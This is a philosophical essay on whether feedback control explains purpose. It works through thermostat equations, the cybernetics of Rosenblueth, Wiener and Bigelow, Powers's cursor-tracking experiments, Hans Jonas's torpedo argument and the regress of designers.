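# Can feedback control alone explain goal-directed behaviour? The argument from the engineer and the regress of designers

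## What a feedback controller does and what it leaves open

In negative feedback, the measured gap between an actual value and a set value drives action that shrinks the gap. Household thermostats, torpedoes that home in on the sound of a ship, and the spinning-ball governor James Watt used to steady his steam engines all work this way. Such devices interest philosophers because their behaviour looks purposeful, in that they reach the same outcome from different starting points and despite disturbances. Such behaviour is called goal-directed, though philosophers dispute whether a thing needs something more to qualify.

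In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow argued that feedback could account for purposeful behaviour in animals and people as well as in machines. Explaining an action by its goal had seemed to require a future state to affect the present. As Cziko (2000) recounts in *The Engineering of Purpose*, they argued that present causes with present effects were enough, as long as the causation was circular. Critics have answered that somebody had to put the goal into the machine. Much of the disagreement is about what a control loop explains and what it assumes, which a numerical example of a single loop makes fairly easy to see.

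### Once round the loop

In a room with a heater and a thermostat, a sensor on the wall turns the temperature of the air around it into a signal. The thermostat subtracts this signal from the set point, the value toward which the system drives the sensed temperature. The result is the error, and its sign matters as much as its size. With a set point of 20 degrees, a room at 17 gives an error of plus 3, and the plus sign means the room is too cold. The error drives the heater, which warms the room while heat leaks out through the walls, and the sensor measures the resulting temperature. This circuit of sensor, comparison, action and effect on the surroundings is a control loop. Engineers call it closed, unlike an open-loop heater, which runs at a rate that does not depend on the room's temperature.

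A closed loop is hard to describe in ordinary terms of cause and effect because the heater affects the room and the room affects the heater. Åström and Murray (2008) warn in *Feedback Systems* that one therefore has to analyse the loop as a whole.

Many domestic thermostats simply switch the heating on and off. Franklin, Powell and Emami-Naeini, in *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, follow one of these through a cold morning. It is 50°F outside, and at six o'clock the setting steps up from 55°F to 65°F. The furnace runs until the room is slightly above 65, shuts off, and comes on again once the room has fallen slightly below. The temperature then goes up and down around the setting for the rest of the day. Åström and Murray put such swings down to overreaction, since a tiny change in the error throws the heater from nothing to full power. A gentler device supplies heat in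 proportion to the error, and it is also easier to write down:

```
C dT/dt = K(r − T) − h(T − T_out)
```

Here T is the temperature of the room, T_out the temperature outdoors and r the set point. K, the gain, is the number of units of heat that the heater supplies for each degree of error. The room loses h units for each degree by which it is warmer than the outdoors, and C is the amount of heat that warms it by one degree. The right-hand side is therefore heat in minus heat out. When the two are equal the room stops changing, at a temperature

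```
T* = (K r + h T_out) / (K + h)
```

With K = 9, h = 1 and r = 20, the room settles at 180/10, or 18 degrees, when it is 0 degrees outside, and at 19 degrees when it is 10 degrees outside. A heater fixed at 18 units also brings the room to 18 degrees on the colder day, but it keeps the room 18 degrees warmer than the outdoors at any outdoor temperature.

| Outdoors | Room with feedback | Heat the loop supplies | Room with heater fixed at 18 units |
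|---|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees | 18 degrees | 18 units | 18 degrees |
| 10 degrees | 19 degrees | 9 units | 28 degrees |

The room never reaches 20 degrees, because at 20 the error would be zero, the heater would be off and the room would cool. A standing error of 2 degrees is needed to produce the 18 units of heat required on the cold day. A larger gain narrows the shortfall (with K at 99 the room would settle at 19.8), but real loops contain delays, and too high a gain can make them oscillate. Franklin and colleagues compare this to the squeal of a public-address system when someone turns the amplifier up too far. The usual cure for the shortfall is integral action, which adds up the error over time, so that the heat keeps rising as long as any error remains. Åström and Murray note that such a controller may not settle, but has no error left if it does.

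The third column of the table shows that the heat supplied falls by half between the two days, and this variation keeps the room temperature nearly steady. Cziko generalises the point in *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, where he writes that a control system controls what it senses and must vary what it does. The system does not need to sense the disturbances. The thermostat can do its job with information only about the temperature at its sensor, and none about the weather or an open window.

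The loop's advantage over the fixed heater depends on both K and h. When the outside temperature changes by ten degrees, the fixed-heater room changes by ten degrees and the controlled room by one, a reduction by a factor of (K + h)/h. The controlled room also recovers ten times as fast from a temporary disturbance. The cruise control that Franklin and colleagues analyse has the same structure with a higher gain. With an open-loop controller set for 65 miles an hour, a 1 percent slope slows the car by 5 miles an hour. Feedback makes the speed 101 times less sensitive to the slope, but the car runs about 1 percent below the set speed on level ground.

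A room with no heater also returns to a fixed value after a disturbance, the outdoor temperature, but nobody would call that control. Heylighen and Joslyn, in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness*, distinguish the two cases by whether the system must do work. A merely stable system returns to its equilibrium by itself, whereas a goal-directed one has to intervene to hold a state that would not otherwise be an equilibrium, such as eighteen degrees indoors on a freezing day.

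### What the equation takes as given

All of this follows from the equation once it has its numbers. The numbers, and the physical connections behind the letters, come from elsewhere.

The set point is the clearest example of what a feedback controller leaves open. The equation does not determine whether r is 20 or 5; somebody chose the value by turning a dial. Franklin and colleagues describe some newer thermostats that learn a household's preferred temperatures, partly from a motion detector that registers whether anyone is at home. In those devices another mechanism sets r, and the account must now assume the rule by which that mechanism learns.

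The set point may also differ from the outcome people want. With the dial at 20, the room on the cold day stays at 18. Engineers commonly correct such a shortfall by adjusting the setting, and here a setting of about 22.2 would bring the room to 20. Anyone who holds that the device's goal is simply the value stored inside it then has to decide whether the goal is 22.2 or 20.

The sign of the gain matters even more than its size. Suppose an installer crosses two wires, so that K becomes −9, and the machine can chill the room as well as heat it. Start the room at exactly 20 degrees with 0 outside. The error is zero and the machine does nothing, so the room cools a little. Now the machine chills it, and the further the temperature falls, the harder the machine chills. There is still a balance point at 22.5 degrees, but it is unstable. A room slightly warmer than that heats up faster and faster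 until the machine reaches its limit. This is positive feedback, which in Cziko's description drives a system to extremes. The parts are the same as before and the dial still reads 20, but the room moves away from 20. The equation describes this room as accurately as the other one, so calling the wiring a mistake requires a fact that the equation does not contain.

The loop also depends on what the sensor measures. Franklin and colleagues give the example of a thermostat near a roaring fireplace, which can hold its own corner at 68°F while someone in the study freezes. They also repeat a story about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a thermometer reading below 300 degrees. His supervisor found him holding the thermometer under a cold tap while the batch overheated, and the two got out just before the explosion. The worker was part of the feedback loop, and he kept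 the sensed value where he was told to. But his instructions relied on the thermometer being placed where it would measure the batch's temperature, and he could not ensure that by controlling the reading, however carefully he did it.

The same is true of the output. The philosopher Daniel Dennett points out in *True Believers* (1981) that a thermostat's control mechanism, attached to different input and output devices, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. T would stand for litres or miles an hour, but the comparison inside the box would stay the same. So what the loop is about depends on what somebody attached the box to, not just on what is inside it.

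### Three questions that sound like one

Someone who asks why the room is at 18 degrees may be asking any of at least three questions: how the heater is being steered now, why it is steered towards this temperature and not another, and whose goal that temperature is. People who argue about feedback often confuse these questions, because the word "purpose" can appear in an answer to any of them.

Given the set point, the gain, the leak and the weather, we can use the equation to calculate the room's temperature and how it got there. The equation doesn't explain where the set point and the wiring came from. Dennett notices this ambiguity between origin and mechanism when he asks why we can predict a thermostat's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. One answer is that somebody designed it well, which is true but not very informative. The other is to explain how the machinery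 works.

Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, draws a similar distinction using a computer mouse. Moving the mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are its structuring causes. Likewise, a drop in temperature triggers the heater, and the wiring and settings are the reason it has that effect. Asking why the heater works towards 20 degrees therefore means asking how its wiring and settings came to be as they are. Tugby (2024), in *Teleology*, presents a biological version of this distinction, taken from the philosopher Justin Garson, between asking why a trait is there and asking what it does.

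We can know how a controller works and why it has its set point without knowing whose goal the outcome serves. A tenant might set a thermostat to 20 for her orchids, then move out and take them with her. The next tenant finds the room comfortable and leaves the dial alone. The heater runs as before, and the orchids still explain why the dial is at 20, but the warmth now serves the new tenant.

What philosophers call an extrinsic purpose is one that a thing has because a maker or user gave it that purpose. Cutting is the extrinsic purpose of a knife, and Tugby observes that a knife can have this function even if it never cuts anything. The knife has no sensor and corrects no errors, so an extrinsic purpose does not require a control loop.

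An intrinsic purpose belongs to the thing itself, whatever anyone else wants of it. The standard example is an animal, such as a fox, which hunts to feed itself and would do so even if nobody had any use for foxes. Nicholson (2013), in *Organisms ≠ Machines*, bases his contrast between organisms and machines on whether their purposes are intrinsic. He borrows an illustration from the philosopher Peter McLaughlin. An elephant's heart pumps blood for the good of the elephant, while the pump in an air conditioner circulates cooling fluid for the good of whoever made or bought the machine.

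One creature can have both kinds of purpose. A farmer keeps a hen for its eggs, and the hen scratches about to feed itself. Nicholson allows for such cases by saying that human users have hijacked an activity the organism carries on for itself. The definitions also leave open whether any machine could have an intrinsic purpose. Nicholson thinks that machines have only the extrinsic kind, but that claim needs an argument beyond the definitions.

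A thermostat's feedback loop works towards 20 degrees because an engineer chose the sensor, the wiring and the dial so that people could keep a room warm. The goal of warmth seems to belong to that engineer, or to the customer. Critics of the feedback account base the argument from the engineer on this point.

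## The case that feedback is enough

Defenders of the feedback account can grant that an engineer chose the thermostat's set point. In their view, a goal need only be a state that a system works to restore, and wanting need only be having some of that work left to do.

### The torpedo and the glass of water

The account grew out of war work. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Wiener and Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The device did not succeed, but the work led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as reducing the gap between the present state and an intended one.

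Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, generalised the idea by ignoring what things are made of and considering only how an object and its surroundings affect each other. They classified behaviour in steps. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy. A thrown stone is passive, and so is a soaring bird, because it controls energy that stays in the air around it. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", where a goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event.

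Purposeful behaviour may or may not use feedback. A torpedo that homes in on a ship uses it. A frog striking at a fly does not, because the strike is over before new information about the fly can reach the frog's muscles. Feedback may or may not be predictive. An amoeba follows the source that attracts it, while a cat chasing a mouse runs to where the mouse will be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow suggest that people may differ from other mammals partly in how many orders of prediction they can manage.

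Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow waver on whether a frog striking at a fly uses feedback. Elsewhere in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" they say that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, because some signal from the goal has to direct it at some time. The frog does see the fly before it strikes, so perhaps they thought that was enough. In that case, they use "feedback" to cover more than correcting an error during the movement.

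Rosenblueth and his colleagues thought that only some machines behave purposefully. A roulette wheel is designed to behave without purpose. A clock serves somebody's purpose but does not run toward any final condition, and a gun can be fired at random as easily as at a target. They call the torpedo "intrinsically purposeful", but they mean less by this than a philosopher would. They mean that the torpedo does its own aiming, whereas a gun is aimed by the person holding it. This leaves open whose purpose it is that the ship should sink.

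"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" extends the account to people with the example of someone drinking a glass of water. She selects an outcome, and the movements follow without her commanding particular muscles to contract in a particular order. The paper argues that this is why physiologists who stimulated the motor cortex had failed to reproduce voluntary action, since an electrode triggers an output but not a purpose.

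Rosenblueth and colleagues' most striking evidence is the behaviour of a patient with disease of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. He shows no obvious trouble at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water, his hand swings in wider and wider arcs as it nears his mouth, and the water spills. A machine that steers toward a moving light will do much the same if its feedback lacks damping. It overshoots, corrects too strongly, and overshoots by more in the other direction. They therefore conjecture that the cerebellum's main job is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. They offer no measurements, and the two similar wobbles could have different causes. Still, this is the right sort of evidence for their view, because a badly tuned feedback loop naturally produces this pattern. If a voluntary movement were just an act of will followed by a contraction, there would be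 no particular reason for damage to produce it.

The three men define teleological behaviour as behaviour controlled by negative feedback, that is, by the difference between the object's present state and "the final state interpreted as the purpose". They set causality aside as beyond the scope of their paper, although *The Engineering of Purpose* credits them with replacing future causes with circular ones.

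### Taylor's objection and the car that chases a man

Both definitions use the word "interpreted". The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected that such definitions were much too loose. Rosenblueth and his colleagues count any change in a thing's relation to its surroundings as behaviour, so a still object "behaves" if other things move around it. They never define "correlation", and Taylor took it to mean only some mutual relationship.

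A clockwork car runs across the floor and stops against a chair leg. It has supplied its own energy and ended in a definite spatial relation to another object, so the definition of purpose allows an observer to interpret the chair leg as its goal. Requiring feedback as well excludes the car, because no signals from the chair leg guide it. But an error is relative to a goal, so an observer has to identify the goal before he can say that anything is correcting an error. Taylor doubted that anyone could identify a machine's goal without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

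Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950), in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, answered him the same year, remarking that he seemed to have objected to almost everything in their earlier paper. In a passage that *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes, they imagine a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They ask what important difference it would make to the analysis if mechanical sense organs and controls, rather than a driver, guided the car.

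This argument has some force from the pedestrian's point of view. If he steps to the left and the car swings left, he knows it is aiming at him, whether or not anyone is driving. He is still interpreting the car's behaviour, but its response limits how he can interpret it. If he had hoped the car was heading for the lamp-post behind him, one sidestep would show him he was wrong. He still could not tell whether the goal was the car's own or that of someone who had sent it.

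Rosenblueth and Wiener also complained that Taylor had offered no account of purpose himself. Taylor conceded this and gave one based on belief and desire, neither of which has to be conscious. If purposes require desires, then anyone who thinks feedback is enough has to show that a feedback loop can supply a desire. Taylor also raised the separate problem of people who look for things that are not there.

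### Loops that set other loops

Anyone arguing that feedback is enough needs to explain where set points come from, and the early cyberneticists had little to offer. *The Things We Do* points out that the index of Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948) lists purpose only in connection with "purpose tremor".

William Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, thought that Wiener's diagrams had also misled a generation of life scientists. The diagrams show an arrow labelled "input" entering the loop from outside. Psychologists naturally read this arrow as a stimulus, but it is the set point, which engineers draw as an input because people operate a machine by adjusting it. In an organism, Powers argues, the set point arises inside and nobody else can adjust it directly. He regards "purpose" as another name for the set point.

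In his account, the set point comes from another loop. In *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, the neuroscientist Henry Yin (2013) describes how the output of a higher loop becomes the set point of a lower one. The higher loop specifies what the lower one should end up sensing, not what it should do.

Driving shows how this works across three levels. Suppose a car travelling at 90 kilometres an hour has drifted half a metre to the left of where its driver wants it. Suppose also (the numbers are invented) that she aims two degrees to the right for each metre she is out of place, and turns the wheel ten degrees for each degree by which the car points the wrong way. At the first moment the loops stand like this:

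| Loop | What it senses | Set point | Error | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane position | Place of the car in the lane | Middle of the lane | Half a metre | A heading 1 degree to the right |
| Heading | Direction the car points | 1 degree to the right | 1 degree | A wheel angle 10 degrees to the right |
| Wheel angle | Felt position of the hands | 10 degrees to the right | 10 degrees | Force in the arm muscles |

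Her arms turn the wheel and the car begins to turn. As it does, the heading error shrinks, and so does the wheel angle she needs. The desired heading also shrinks as the car moves back across the lane. In an ordinary car she would make up most of the half metre in about two seconds. Nobody, including the driver, decided on a wheel angle of ten degrees. It became a set point because of an error higher up and stopped being one when that error went away.

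If a rut pulls on the wheel, the bottom loop resists before the car has changed direction much, so the loops above it need no information about ruts or stiff steering. Yin adds that a higher loop cannot achieve its goal by acting on the muscles directly. If something forced the driver's arms to turn the wheel while the set point for the wheel stayed the same, her bottom loop would treat the movement as a disturbance and undo it.

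Yin also observes that higher levels of the hierarchy explain why something is done, and lower levels explain how. The driver turns the wheel to change the car's heading, changes the heading to get back to the middle of the lane, and keeps to the middle of the lane because she is driving to work. This is a considerable gain over the single thermostat, whose equation takes its set point as given, because every set point except the highest is now explained by more feedback.

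### What Powers's subjects did

Powers tested parts of this picture with a screen and a handle. A practised subject watched a cursor, a short bar of light that moved up and down over a fixed grid of dots. Sixty times a second, a computer set the cursor's position by adding the handle's position to a disturbance that varied slowly and at random. The subject had no way to sense the disturbance itself. Each run lasted about a minute. Powers used a new random disturbance for every run because a critic had suggested that subjects were memorising the regular waves he used at first.

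In the simplest experiment, Powers asked subjects to keep the cursor level with the middle row of dots. The cursor's root-mean-square deviation from that row was typically about 2 percent of full scale, while the handle traced a near mirror image of the disturbance. The correlation between disturbance and handle was normally above .99 in magnitude, and Powers himself could often reach .998. The correlation between cursor and handle was normally below .1.

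The first of these correlations shows only that the subject did the task well. If the cursor is the sum of handle and disturbance, anyone who keeps it nearly still has to move the handle opposite to the disturbance. The low correlation is more interesting, because an experimenter looking for the stimulus behind the hand movements would discard the cursor, which hardly correlates with them, even though the disturbance could reach the subject only through the cursor.

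Powers estimated from simulations that the loop gain for most practised subjects was negative and at least 30 in size. Loop gain is the effect that comes back when a change of one unit goes once round the loop. When it is negative, the fraction of a steady disturbance that gets through is one divided by one plus the size of the gain. The room with the proportional heater had a loop gain of −9, so a tenth of the disturbance got through. By this estimate, at most about one part in 31 got through for most of Powers's practised subjects.

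In another version, Powers altered the link between handle and cursor so that moving the handle had three times as much effect at the edges of the screen as at the centre. Most subjects noticed no difference and did just as well. Their hand movements had changed shape to compensate. The link produced the curve relating those movements to the disturbance, but somebody who plotted it would think he was measuring the person. Powers then reversed the link's effect near the middle of the range, which turned negative feedback into positive there. Some people complained that the handle was broken, but they learned to skip quickly across that stretch. Powers also tried a three-level computer model, and he could not tell its results from a real subject's, except for the first move.

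Powers also put four cursors on the screen, each with its own disturbance, and one handle that moved two of them up as it moved the other two down. A subject picked one cursor and held it steady. To find out which, Powers compared how much each cursor moved with how much it would have moved if the handle and the disturbances had been unrelated. As a check, he covered the chosen cursor with cardboard, and the subject lost control of it, whereas covering the other three made no difference. Subjects could also keep two cursors level or hold three in a straight line, and Powers counted at least sixteen aspects of the display that someone could control with that one handle.

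This is good evidence that people who do such tasks run a negative feedback loop through what they see, because a memorised routine could not have cancelled the disturbance. It is weaker evidence about how simple the loop is. A subject who kept track of her own hand could work out the disturbance from the cursor and cancel it, and over a minute of tracking the result might look much the same. Powers gives typical runs without saying how many people he tested, and he says that he is not modelling the subject's interior in the basic experiment.

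Subjects in the first experiment aimed at the middle row because Powers asked them to, which raises the question of whose goal it was. Powers replies that only the subject can change the set point. If a subject holds the cursor somewhere else, the experimenter can only stop and persuade him to aim differently. In a second experiment, Powers asked people to hold the cursor at some other position without saying which, and they chose one and held it just as well.

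### Wanting as an uncorrected error

If a set point is a purpose, the error is the natural candidate for a desire. In 2025 the bloggers Slime Mold Time Mold built a psychology on this idea in *The Mind in the Wheel*, a series of 14 posts. In their first example, the brain measures the concentration of the blood plasma and compares it with a target of around 280 to 295 milliosmoles per kilogram, and thirst is the difference. Their rule is that whatever successful behaviour drives to zero must be the error. Drinking brings thirst to zero and the plasma concentration to about 290, so thirst is the error and the concentration is what the loop controls.

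They treat hunger and cold the same way. Fear is the gap between the danger a person perceives and the danger she will accept. Shame is probably an error signal for social status, though they admit it is hard to know what the loop would measure. In their account, happiness comes from an error going away, and it is greater when the error was large and went quickly, so a glass of iced water on a hot day gives more happiness when drunk at once than over an hour.

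Powers had already derived something more exact for animals that work for food. If a rat gets one pellet for every n presses of a lever, and it acts so as to keep its supply of food at p pellets a minute, then

```
presses per minute = n × (p − f)
```

where f is the number of free pellets that the experimenter drops into the dish each minute. With p at 2 and ten presses to the pellet, the rat should press 20 times a minute. If the experimenter doubles the price, it should press 40 times. If he gives it one free pellet a minute at the old price, it should press 10 times, and with two it should stop. Powers cites earlier findings that fit this pattern, and allows that extreme schedules would upset it because of the effort they demand. The rat works harder when food costs more, and the equation yields this without any reference to how much it enjoys its food.

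The view that wanting something means having an uncorrected error needs some repair. Someone who has just drunk a litre of water still wants to stay alive and hydrated, and a parent may want a healthy child to be healthy, though in both cases the error is zero. A defender can say that lasting desires are set points and only cravings are errors. This seems right, but it means giving up the original definition of wanting. Effort causes a similar problem. Powers's tracking data suggested a loop whose output depends on accumulated error, and such a loop can keep pushing steadily when the current error is zero.

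Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain's innate drives to inform AI safety, agrees that such feedback is real and important but thinks Slime Mold Time Mold have described it too neatly. His main example is a group of neurons in the hypothalamus closely involved in hunger. A hormone from the empty stomach excites them, and hormones from a full gut and from fat cells inhibit them. Their outputs affect the urge to eat, pain tolerance and how much heat the body produces. Byrnes accepts that this is feedback control, but he doubts that it contains a set point, a comparator and an error signal, except in a loose sense.

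The objection is more damaging to some versions of the theory than to others. The proportional thermostat supplies K(r − T) units of heat, which equals Kr − KT. An engineer could build the device from a constant supply of Kr units and a brake that removes K units for each degree of temperature. The room would behave exactly as before, but no part of the machine would store the set point r or compare anything with it. Someone studying the device could still calculate r. This would not be a problem for Rosenblueth and his colleagues, who deliberately left out internal structure. It is a bigger problem for Powers and Yin, who identify a purpose with a signal inside the organism, because this machine has no such signal. In a July 2026 note, Byrnes refers readers to a literature that uses the term "settling points" in place of "set points".

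Byrnes's other complaint concerns pleasure. He suggests that it is reasonable to say that food corrects a shortage of food, but that the claim becomes "basically tautological" when extended to say that laughing at a joke corrects a shortage of laughter, or that heroin corrects "insufficient heroin". He prefers to say that pleasure signals that something good is happening now, and that correcting an imbalance is one important case. This fits more of the examples, though it leaves "good" unexplained. Byrnes also notes that angry people tend to look for further reasons to be angry, which is odd if anger is an error they are trying to reduce to zero.

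Slime Mold Time Mold expect some of this resistance. They accept that their definition makes hunger an emotion but not happiness, and they compare the change to when people began to class the Earth as a planet and stopped classing the Sun as one. Redefining a word is legitimate if the new category is useful. This one probably is useful for thirst and cold, but it seems misleading for anger, given Byrnes's evidence.

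### Whether it matters who built the loop

Powers classifies systems by the sign and size of their loop gain, which anyone can estimate by disturbing a system, without knowing its history. The same test works on a driver, a rat or a thermostat. If it shows that something is holding a quantity steady against disturbances, then on this view that thing has the goal of keeping the quantity steady, whoever made it and for whatever reason. Rosenblueth and his colleagues took the same view in 1943. They wrote that the ultimate model of a cat is another cat, whether it was born to a cat or synthesised in a laboratory.

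On this view, we can say definitely what a device's goal is, even where its designer's intentions would mislead us. The heater with the crossed wires does not have the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees, even though everyone involved meant it to. The thermostat by the fireplace has a goal for the temperature of its own corner, not of the study. Some people will find these answers perverse, but we can use them to predict what the device will do next, which we cannot do from the installer's intentions.

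Powers also answers the suspicion that the theory borrows its idea of purpose from machines that people made for their own purposes. He thinks the borrowing went the other way. Before the 1930s, a person had to do jobs such as watching a meter and adjusting a valve to keep a liquid's acidity constant. To automate such jobs, engineers had to work out what that person was sensing, comparing and doing, and then build a machine that did the same. On his account, the servomechanism imitates a living controller, and the engineer gave it an organisation that he already had himself.

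Not everyone who shares Powers's theory would say that a thermostat has a goal of its own. Yin calls it a teleological machine, but he says that the preferred temperature belongs to the user, because the user sets it, and that organisms serve no user. Strictly speaking, this is still a claim about present organisation, since it depends on who can change the set point now and on what the loop serves. But it separates these two criteria, which the 1943 paper conflated. A torpedo resembles an animal by the first criterion, because nobody can adjust its target once it is out of reach, but it resembles a thermostat by the second, because it has nothing like blood sugar or body temperature to regulate.

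### What is left at the top

Slime Mold Time Mold point out that one control system can act on the world by changing the set point of another, as a person does when she turns up the heating. The thermostat is then the lowest loop in a hierarchy, and the higher loops are in her. Those loops determine the thermostat's set point, just as a driver's control loops determine the angle of the steering wheel, which leaves the question of what determines her own set points.

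Yin accepts that the hierarchy must have a top level, with no loop above it. He places what the cybernetician Ross Ashby called essential variables at this level. These are quantities, such as blood sugar and body temperature, that must stay within limits for the animal to live. In one of Yin's examples, receptors in a neck artery sense blood pressure, neurons in the brainstem compare the signal with their own built-in firing rate, and the difference alters the heart rate. A newborn baby already has loops like this one, which let it sweat when it is hot, but it cannot crawl away from a fire. Yin thinks the rest of the hierarchy serves these loops by sensing things they cannot sense, such as smoke, and by using muscles they do not control.

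The hierarchy explains the wheel angle by the lane position, and the lane position ultimately by the needs of a body. But no higher loop explains the firing rate in the brainstem. Yin says that the top loops are innately organised, which is surely true but itself needs explaining. If another loop set that firing rate, the same question would arise about that loop, and if something else did, then feedback has not explained every set point. Powers himself proposed a further process, a trial-and-error rewiring that he called reorganisation.

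Byrnes's joke about insufficient heroin suggests a more general worry, that a set point may only restate the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Someone can posit a set point for anything an animal regularly brings about. Byrnes gives the example of people short of iodine who turn out to prefer iodised salt. They might have an innate loop that controls iodine, or they might equally have learned that a certain taste comes before feeling better. He says that finding no such preference would not rule out the loop either.

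Attributing a set point to a system does more than redescribe its behaviour when it lets us predict how the system will respond to disturbances that nobody has tried yet, or what will happen if it loses a particular sense. When Powers found that a subject was controlling only the third of four cursors, he could predict that covering that cursor with a strip of cardboard would destroy her control and that covering the others would not. A mere description of her hand movements would not have told him that.

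A set point lets us predict that a system will resist being pushed away from it. If we say that a body stays at 37 degrees because that is its set point, we can predict that it will sweat in a sauna and shiver in the snow, but we haven't explained why the set point is 37.

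## The case that the purpose belongs to the engineer

Engineers chose how a homing torpedo would steer, and somebody in a navy chose to fire it at a ship, whereas no engineer chose 37 degrees for the human body. The argument from the engineer starts from cases like the torpedo. It holds that what the builder of a feedback device wanted explains the device's goal, so feedback cannot explain wanting.

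### Jonas and the torpedo

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave an influential version of the argument in the early 1950s, when cybernetics was new and its founders were confident. Sachs writes in *Naturalized Teleology* that their conferences were first called the Macy Conferences in Circular Causality and Teleological Mechanisms. By 1948 Wiener was writing that the quarrel between mechanists and vitalists, who thought that life needed a non-physical principle, was badly posed. Jonas had no complaint about the engineering but, on Sachs's reading, objected to the further claim that ideas such as feedback and information explain animal behaviour and human thought literally, and not just by analogy.

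Jonas begins his argument with the parts of the torpedo. Noise from a ship's propellers shakes a microphone, the current from the microphone trips a relay, and the relay moves the rudder. Each part responds to whatever acts on it, and would respond the same way if the noise came from a whale, so none of them seeks the ship.

Jonas then supposes that a human pilot steers the torpedo. Now something does seek the ship, but it is the pilot, who uses the torpedo as his instrument. If he left, the purpose would go with him. Jonas then replaces the pilot with a relay that connects the sensors to the rudder, as his eyes and hands did. The relay is another mechanical part, with no more purpose than the rudder. Jonas also denies that the purpose could have spread from the empty seat to the whole machine. The purpose of sinking the ship remains, but it belongs to the commander who ordered the firing,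 and the torpedo carries it out.

Jonas therefore separates serving a purpose from having one. Rosenblueth and his colleagues thought it important that the torpedo does its own aiming, but for Jonas that only makes it a more useful instrument. His pilot serves the commander's purpose but also has purposes of his own, such as getting home. If he recognised his brother on the deck of the ship, he might swerve. The relay would steer toward the brother's ship as readily as toward any other, and if it did swerve, the navy would send it for repair. Serving a purpose in this sense amounts to having an extrinsic purpose, and having one amounts to having an intrinsic purpose.

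*Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) similarly suggests that the word "teleology" had changed its meaning by the time the cyberneticists used it. The philosopher Christian Wolff coined it in 1728 for the part of natural philosophy that explains the purposes of things. Two centuries later, the cyberneticists applied it to mechanisms that could steer missiles. The essay's conclusion is more favourable to cybernetics than Jonas's, though, since it defends the feedback loop as a scientifically respectable account of one of the two things people had meant by a final cause.

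Taken alone, Jonas's remark about the parts would also show that the pilot has no purpose, since no cell in his brain seeks the ship. Jonas does not draw that conclusion. Replacing the pilot with a relay is also weaker evidence than it seems. The torpedo seems emptier without the pilot because it has lost his orders, his fear and his brother. But someone who holds that feedback is enough claims only that the torpedo still seeks the ship after the replacement, and a captain who has just watched it follow him through a turn will probably agree.

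Jonas has to explain why a pilot is a whole with purposes of its own while a torpedo is only an assembly of parts. He appeals to need, since an organism has to keep itself going and a torpedo does not. Without that claim, the story of the pilot illustrates the distinction between serving a purpose and having one, but it doesn't show whether a feedback device can have a purpose or only serve one.

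Jonas also objects that the cyberneticist explains everybody's purposes except his own, and everybody's thinking except the thinking that went into the theory. Wiener had a purpose of his own in writing, which was to convince his readers, but he described purpose as something he observed from the outside in cats and torpedoes. Jonas thought we should start from the inside, because we are alive and know from our own case what it is to want something.

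A theorist can answer this charge by including himself in the theory, since nothing in Powers's hierarchy of loops exempts the person who draws the diagram. But he then has to explain where his own set points came from.

### The regress of designers

We can set the argument out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. A feedback device's set point and wiring fix its goal.
2. Something outside the device fixed the set point and the wiring.
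3. That something was an engineer, who wanted the outcome.
4. If the engineer's wanting is also feedback, the same argument applies to the engineer.

So either the series of designers never ends, or it ends with a want that is not feedback.

Jonas supplies the material for the first three premises, and his complaint about the theorist leads naturally to the fourth. He stops at the commander instead of arguing from an infinite series. He thinks the commander plainly has purposes and that feedback cannot explain them.

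Suppose a woman fits a thermostat because she dislikes being cold, and that her dislike is the error signal in a feedback loop that holds her body near 37 degrees. If the argument applies to her, something outside her set up that loop because it wanted her to be warm. Her parents did not wire her brainstem and could not have set it to 35 degrees, though they probably did want her to be warm. So if "designer" is taken literally, the series of designers ends with her.

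Premises 2 and 3 are historical facts about thermostats and torpedoes, but the regress works only if they are true of every feedback system, and no number of examples could show that. The critic needs a general principle, something like "a feedback system has a goal only if something that wanted the outcome gave it that goal". If this principle is true, any goal a feedback system has is borrowed from whatever gave it that goal.

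Some philosophers hold roughly this principle. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, finds in the continental critics of cybernetics the claim that a goal must originate in an agent to whom we can ascribe it. He defends a matching view of artefacts, on which we say what a part or tool is for by saying what it contributes to some agent's goal. If that is right, we cannot use artefacts to explain what a goal is, because we have to refer to an agent's goal to say what an artefact is for. Nahas allows an organism to be the origin of its own goals, so on his version the series can stop at the woman with the thermostat. It stops there because she is an agent, and he does not think that having feedback loops makes her one.

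The series of designers can't be endless, because there was a time before any designers existed. So either some wanting is not feedback, or some feedback system has a goal that nobody gave it. The argument from the engineer therefore shows that we can't hold both that all wanting is feedback and that every feedback system gets its goal from someone else, but it gives no reason to reject one claim rather than the other.

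We could keep both only by assuming a designer outside the history of the world, and even that designer's wants would need a source. Philosophers argued about this long before anyone built a servomechanism.

### Other makers

In Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), the character Cleanthes argues that the order of the world points to a designer with a mind like ours. Philo replies that a plan in God's mind would be an orderly arrangement of ideas, and would need a cause as much as an orderly arrangement of matter does. If its cause is another plan, that plan needs a cause too. Philo compares this to the Indian philosopher who rested the world on an elephant and then had to find something for the elephant to stand on. Philo thinks it is better to stop at the material world and suppose that it contains "the principle of its order within itself".

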